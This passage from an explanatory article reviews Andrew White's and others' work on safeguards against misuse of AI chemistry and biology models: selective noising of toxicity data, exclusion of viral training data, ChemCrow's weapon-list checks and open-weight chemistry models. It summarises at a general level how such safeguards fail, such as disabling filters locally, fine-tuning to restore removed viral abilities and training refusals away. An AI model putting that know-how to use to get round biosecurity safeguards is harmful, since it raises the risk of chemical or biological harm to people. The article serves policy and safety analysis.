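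This work fits White's description of something that had recently seemed far-fetched, and its design was the kind of step that a lack of knowledge used to limit. White did not mention it, though he may have known of it, since the researchers first released it in September 2025. Richard Moulange, who discussed AI-designed bacteriophages in his 80,000 Hours interview, argues that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology.

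The experiment also supports the other half of White's argument. About 95 percent of the designs failed, and specialists had to test them in the laboratory to find the ones that worked. Bacteriophages are among the simplest viruses and do not infect people, so the result does not show that the same method would work for a human virus.

The researchers left viruses that can infect people out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, whom Kovac quotes, praised this precaution but warned that someone could partly undo it by training the models further on data from dangerous viruses. They consider it unclear how easy that would be and how much of the missing ability it would restore.

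## The safeguards White has worked on and what he says of policy

In 2023, Campbell, White and colleagues studied safeguards for dangerous chemical knowledge in the paper that introduced the chain of steps from intent to harm. They treated this knowledge much like private data, in that someone decides which information is sensitive and then limits what other people can get out of a model. They considered doing this at three levels: the model's inputs and outputs, the model itself, and its training data, from which dangerous material can be left out.

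Input and output filters reject risky requests or block dangerous answers. They are easy to build, but a determined user can work out what triggers them, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can switch them off. Campbell and colleagues thought filters might stop people with very little expertise but would have limited effect on anyone else.

Altering the model means making it perform badly on sensitive subjects. This is difficult in chemistry because a group of atoms that makes one molecule toxic may be essential in a harmless one. It also doesn't stop people from building their own models, and a useful chemistry model can be small enough to train on consumer hardware. *SafeMol* (2026) describes safety training that makes models refuse more requests for procedures involving hazardous molecules while still answering legitimate questions about the same molecules. The trained model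 also refuses some requests about harmless molecules.

Campbell and colleagues chose to work on the data because a change there affects every model later trained on it. They argued that deleting the dangerous entries may not be enough, because an accurate model can extrapolate to molecules it has never encountered. Their example was a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a drug-discovery model and rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds with even higher predicted toxicity. The experiment clearly demonstrates dual use, but it is weak evidence against deletion because the model already had a measure of toxicity to optimise for.

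### Selective noising

Campbell and colleagues proposed adding random errors to the sensitive entries before publishing them, rather than deleting them, and called this selective noising. The rest of the dataset stays accurate. They wanted toxicity data to remain widely available because chemists also use it to avoid harming people by accident.

Suppose a dataset describes each molecule by some features *x* and gives a measured property *y*, and someone fits a model that predicts *y* as *f*(*x*). A molecule counts as sensitive if, for example, *y* is above a chosen threshold. The goal is to make the expected squared error much larger for sensitive molecules than for the others:

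E[(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² | sensitive] ≫ E[(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² | not sensitive]

The average E covers both the test molecules and the different models that different samples of data would produce. For a single molecule, the error splits into two parts:

E[(*f*(*x*) − *y*)²] = (E[*f*(*x*)] − *y*)² + Var[*f*(*x*)]

The squared term is the bias, which measures how far the average model is from the truth. Var is the variance, which measures how widely individual models scatter around that average.

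Noise in the labels, the *y* values, mostly adds variance. The labels are too high about as often as too low, so the errors cancel out on average, and someone with enough data can largely remove their effect. Noise in the inputs also adds bias, which more data does not remove.

An example in linear regression shows why. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = 2*x*, where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The fitted slope is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*, which is 2/1 = 2. If we add independent noise to *x*, also with a variance of 1, the covariance is still 2 because the noise is independent of *y*, but the variance of the input doubles, so the slope falls to 2/2 = 1. The model then predicts 3 for a molecule at *x* = 3, whose true value is 6. Noise in *y* would, on average, have left both the covariance and the variance of *x* unchanged, so the slope would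 still have centred on 2.

Statisticians call this flattening "regression dilution". It pulls extreme predictions towards the average, so a model trained on noised toxicity data would tend to predict that the most poisonous molecules are only moderately poisonous. The analysis assumes that the sensitive and ordinary regions depend on separate parts of the model, which Campbell and colleagues acknowledged may not hold. They tested the method on three models of increasing complexity.

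### What happened in the experiments

The simplest test used points scattered around the cubic curve *y* = *x*³ − *x*². The team fitted 100 curves, each to 25 randomly chosen points, and treated either the positive or the negative values of *y* as sensitive. The results matched the theory. Label noise scattered the curves without shifting their average, while input noise flattened them and scattered them somewhat. Deleting the sensitive points produced a large difference in error between the two regions but made the curves less stable in both. Some of that instability may be due to a shortage of data, because the team did not replace the deleted points.

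The second model was a small neural network with 50 inputs. The team trained it on 500 artificial data points generated by another network with random settings, and treated positive outputs as sensitive. Adding noise to the inputs again raised the error mainly in the sensitive region, and raised it more than deletion did.

For the third test, the team trained a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, on real measurements of lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for octanol (an oily liquid) over water. They set the boundary of the sensitive region at four different levels. Because they couldn't add random error to a molecule as one can to a number, they replaced each sensitive molecule with a related one and kept the original measurement. At the high noise level, the substitute had little in common with the molecule it replaced.

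Label noise achieved little here. Deletion generally worked well, and Campbell and colleagues called it "an effective baseline", though they had first argued that it would not be enough. Input noise produced about the same difference in error as deletion, with the advantage that the team could tune it by choosing more or less similar substitutes. They recommended either input noise or deletion.

Tuning would be useful to a data owner who wants to share a rough guide to toxicity but not a precise one. But it also has a safety drawback, because a drug chemist who wants to screen out poisons needs accurate predictions for the most toxic molecules, and the noise reduces accuracy most for those.

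The experiments also don't yet amount to a working safeguard. They used lipophilicity, a harmless property, in place of toxicity, and the team left tests of the method's robustness to future work. In the linear example, anyone who knew how much noise the publisher had added could double the slope and recover the right answer. Campbell and colleagues noted that a state could rebuild the data from its own experiments. Noising also can't protect data that people can already download, and plenty of toxicity data is public. White's team at FutureHouse later drew hundreds of questions about lethal doses from PubChem, a public database, to train a chemistry model.

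### Controls on biological data

The developers of two large biological models chose to leave some viral data out of training, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when viral proteins were left out. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly at predicting the effects of changes to human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

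Deletion was not a complete safeguard in either case. After some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting unseen viral sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Further training can therefore restore at least some of the missing ability, which partly answers the question Inglesby and Hanke raised about AI-designed bacteriophages. But the tests measured prediction, and designing a working virus is harder.

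The evidence on ESM3 is more favourable to White's 2023 argument about extrapolation. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of capabilities and safeguards, red teamers found that the model could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed the relevant sequences. The testers supplied part of the answer, so this is less worrying than a model that can produce such a protein from nothing. The review concludes that safety depends mostly on outside controls such as restricted access and monitoring, because such biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

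Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels to control the most dangerous data before AI developers obtain it. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels cover increasingly sensitive information about viruses, and the highest covers data on how changes to a potential pandemic virus could make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

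Approved researchers would run their code on the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system. They could take out only results that someone had checked, and they could not export the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Selective noising instead gives everyone the dataset with its sensitive part made inaccurate. Restricted access seems better for research on dangerous viruses, where a few specialists need exact data, though it depends on deciding correctly whom to trust.

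The proposal assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to learn it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If models can generally learn such properties without the more specialised data, restricting it will achieve less, and the levels will need revising.

### ChemCrow's safety checks

White's other early safeguards were in ChemCrow. The first version, from April 2023, had a safety tool that gathered a molecule's hazard classification, toxicity data and regulatory status. The tool warned users of dangers but did not block anything.

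Bran and colleagues described a stricter system in a revised preprint. When a user asked how to make a molecule, the program checked it against official lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped the agent if it found a match. A separate tool checked for explosives. Because the program ran these checks regardless of what the language model wrote, they were harder to bypass than an instruction telling the model to behave well. The team withheld the full code because of safety concerns and released a public version with ten of the tools.

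The 2024 journal version added a warning for molecules that are not on the lists but resemble one that is. According to its supplement, the safety steps run every time the agent receives a prompt. So the checks became stricter even as the team softened its warnings. In the preprint, the team said it had created the weapons check "to reduce the risk of misuse". In the journal article, it said the check was meant to reduce "unintended risks", a heading under which Bran and colleagues mainly discuss laboratory accidents and faulty reasoning. They added that developers should consider stronger measures if new tools brought notable new risks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* still describes the checks as protection against misuse.

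Checking molecules against a list is well suited to known weapons. It is less reliable for new compounds like those White had GPT-4 suggest, because the agent stops only for a listed molecule and gives a warning for a similar one. Anyone who runs the public code can also edit it, a weakness of filters that Campbell and colleagues had pointed out.

### ether0 and Kosmos

This weakness matters more for ether0, a chemistry model that FutureHouse released in June 2025 with openly available parameters. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) describes how a team jointly supervised by White trained the model on 640,730 problems, and reports that it beat leading general-purpose models and human experts at designing molecules. The training set included 5,687 multiple-choice questions labelled "safety". These test the model's knowledge of what makes a molecule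 hazardous, which is itself dual-use, but do not teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

A developer who publishes a model's parameters can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with enough skill could train the refusals away. Legitimate users have a reason to do so if the model often refuses harmless requests. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for language models, includes questions on 282 molecules ranging from harmless compounds to chemical weapons. Its scoring penalises both refusing everything and refusing nothing.

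The public version of Kosmos lacks the protein design tools that White mentioned to Latent Space, though he did not give safety as the reason. He pointed out that several companies offer such tools online and that a user could connect them to a general-purpose agent, so leaving them out of Kosmos provides little protection by itself.

### Filters and government

White was more positive about filters in January 2026 than in the 2023 paper. He told Latent Space that developers had put safeguards in place, so that models "will shut down or be filtered" when someone asks for dangerous help with laboratory protocols. The two positions are partly compatible, because the paper was mainly about models that people build or run themselves, whereas a company can monitor a commercial chatbot. But a filter can act too late. *onepot-Bench 0* has a separate category, "partial disclosure", for answers that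 end in a refusal or a shutdown only after the model has revealed relevant chemistry.

White has said less about what governments should do. The ChemCrow papers, which he co-wrote, recommend access controls, safety guidelines and ethical policies, but their discussion of risk does not specify who should enforce them. On Latent Space he said he did not want to get too political, then said the US government was "maybe taking a slower, less intensive look at safety". He thought people elsewhere were thinking hard about the subject.

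White described getting "waves of angst about AI". Sometimes he thinks too little work is going on, and at other times he thinks he should relax because there is plenty of time. He then said his opinion was "not formed fully", and he named no law or commitment that he would support.
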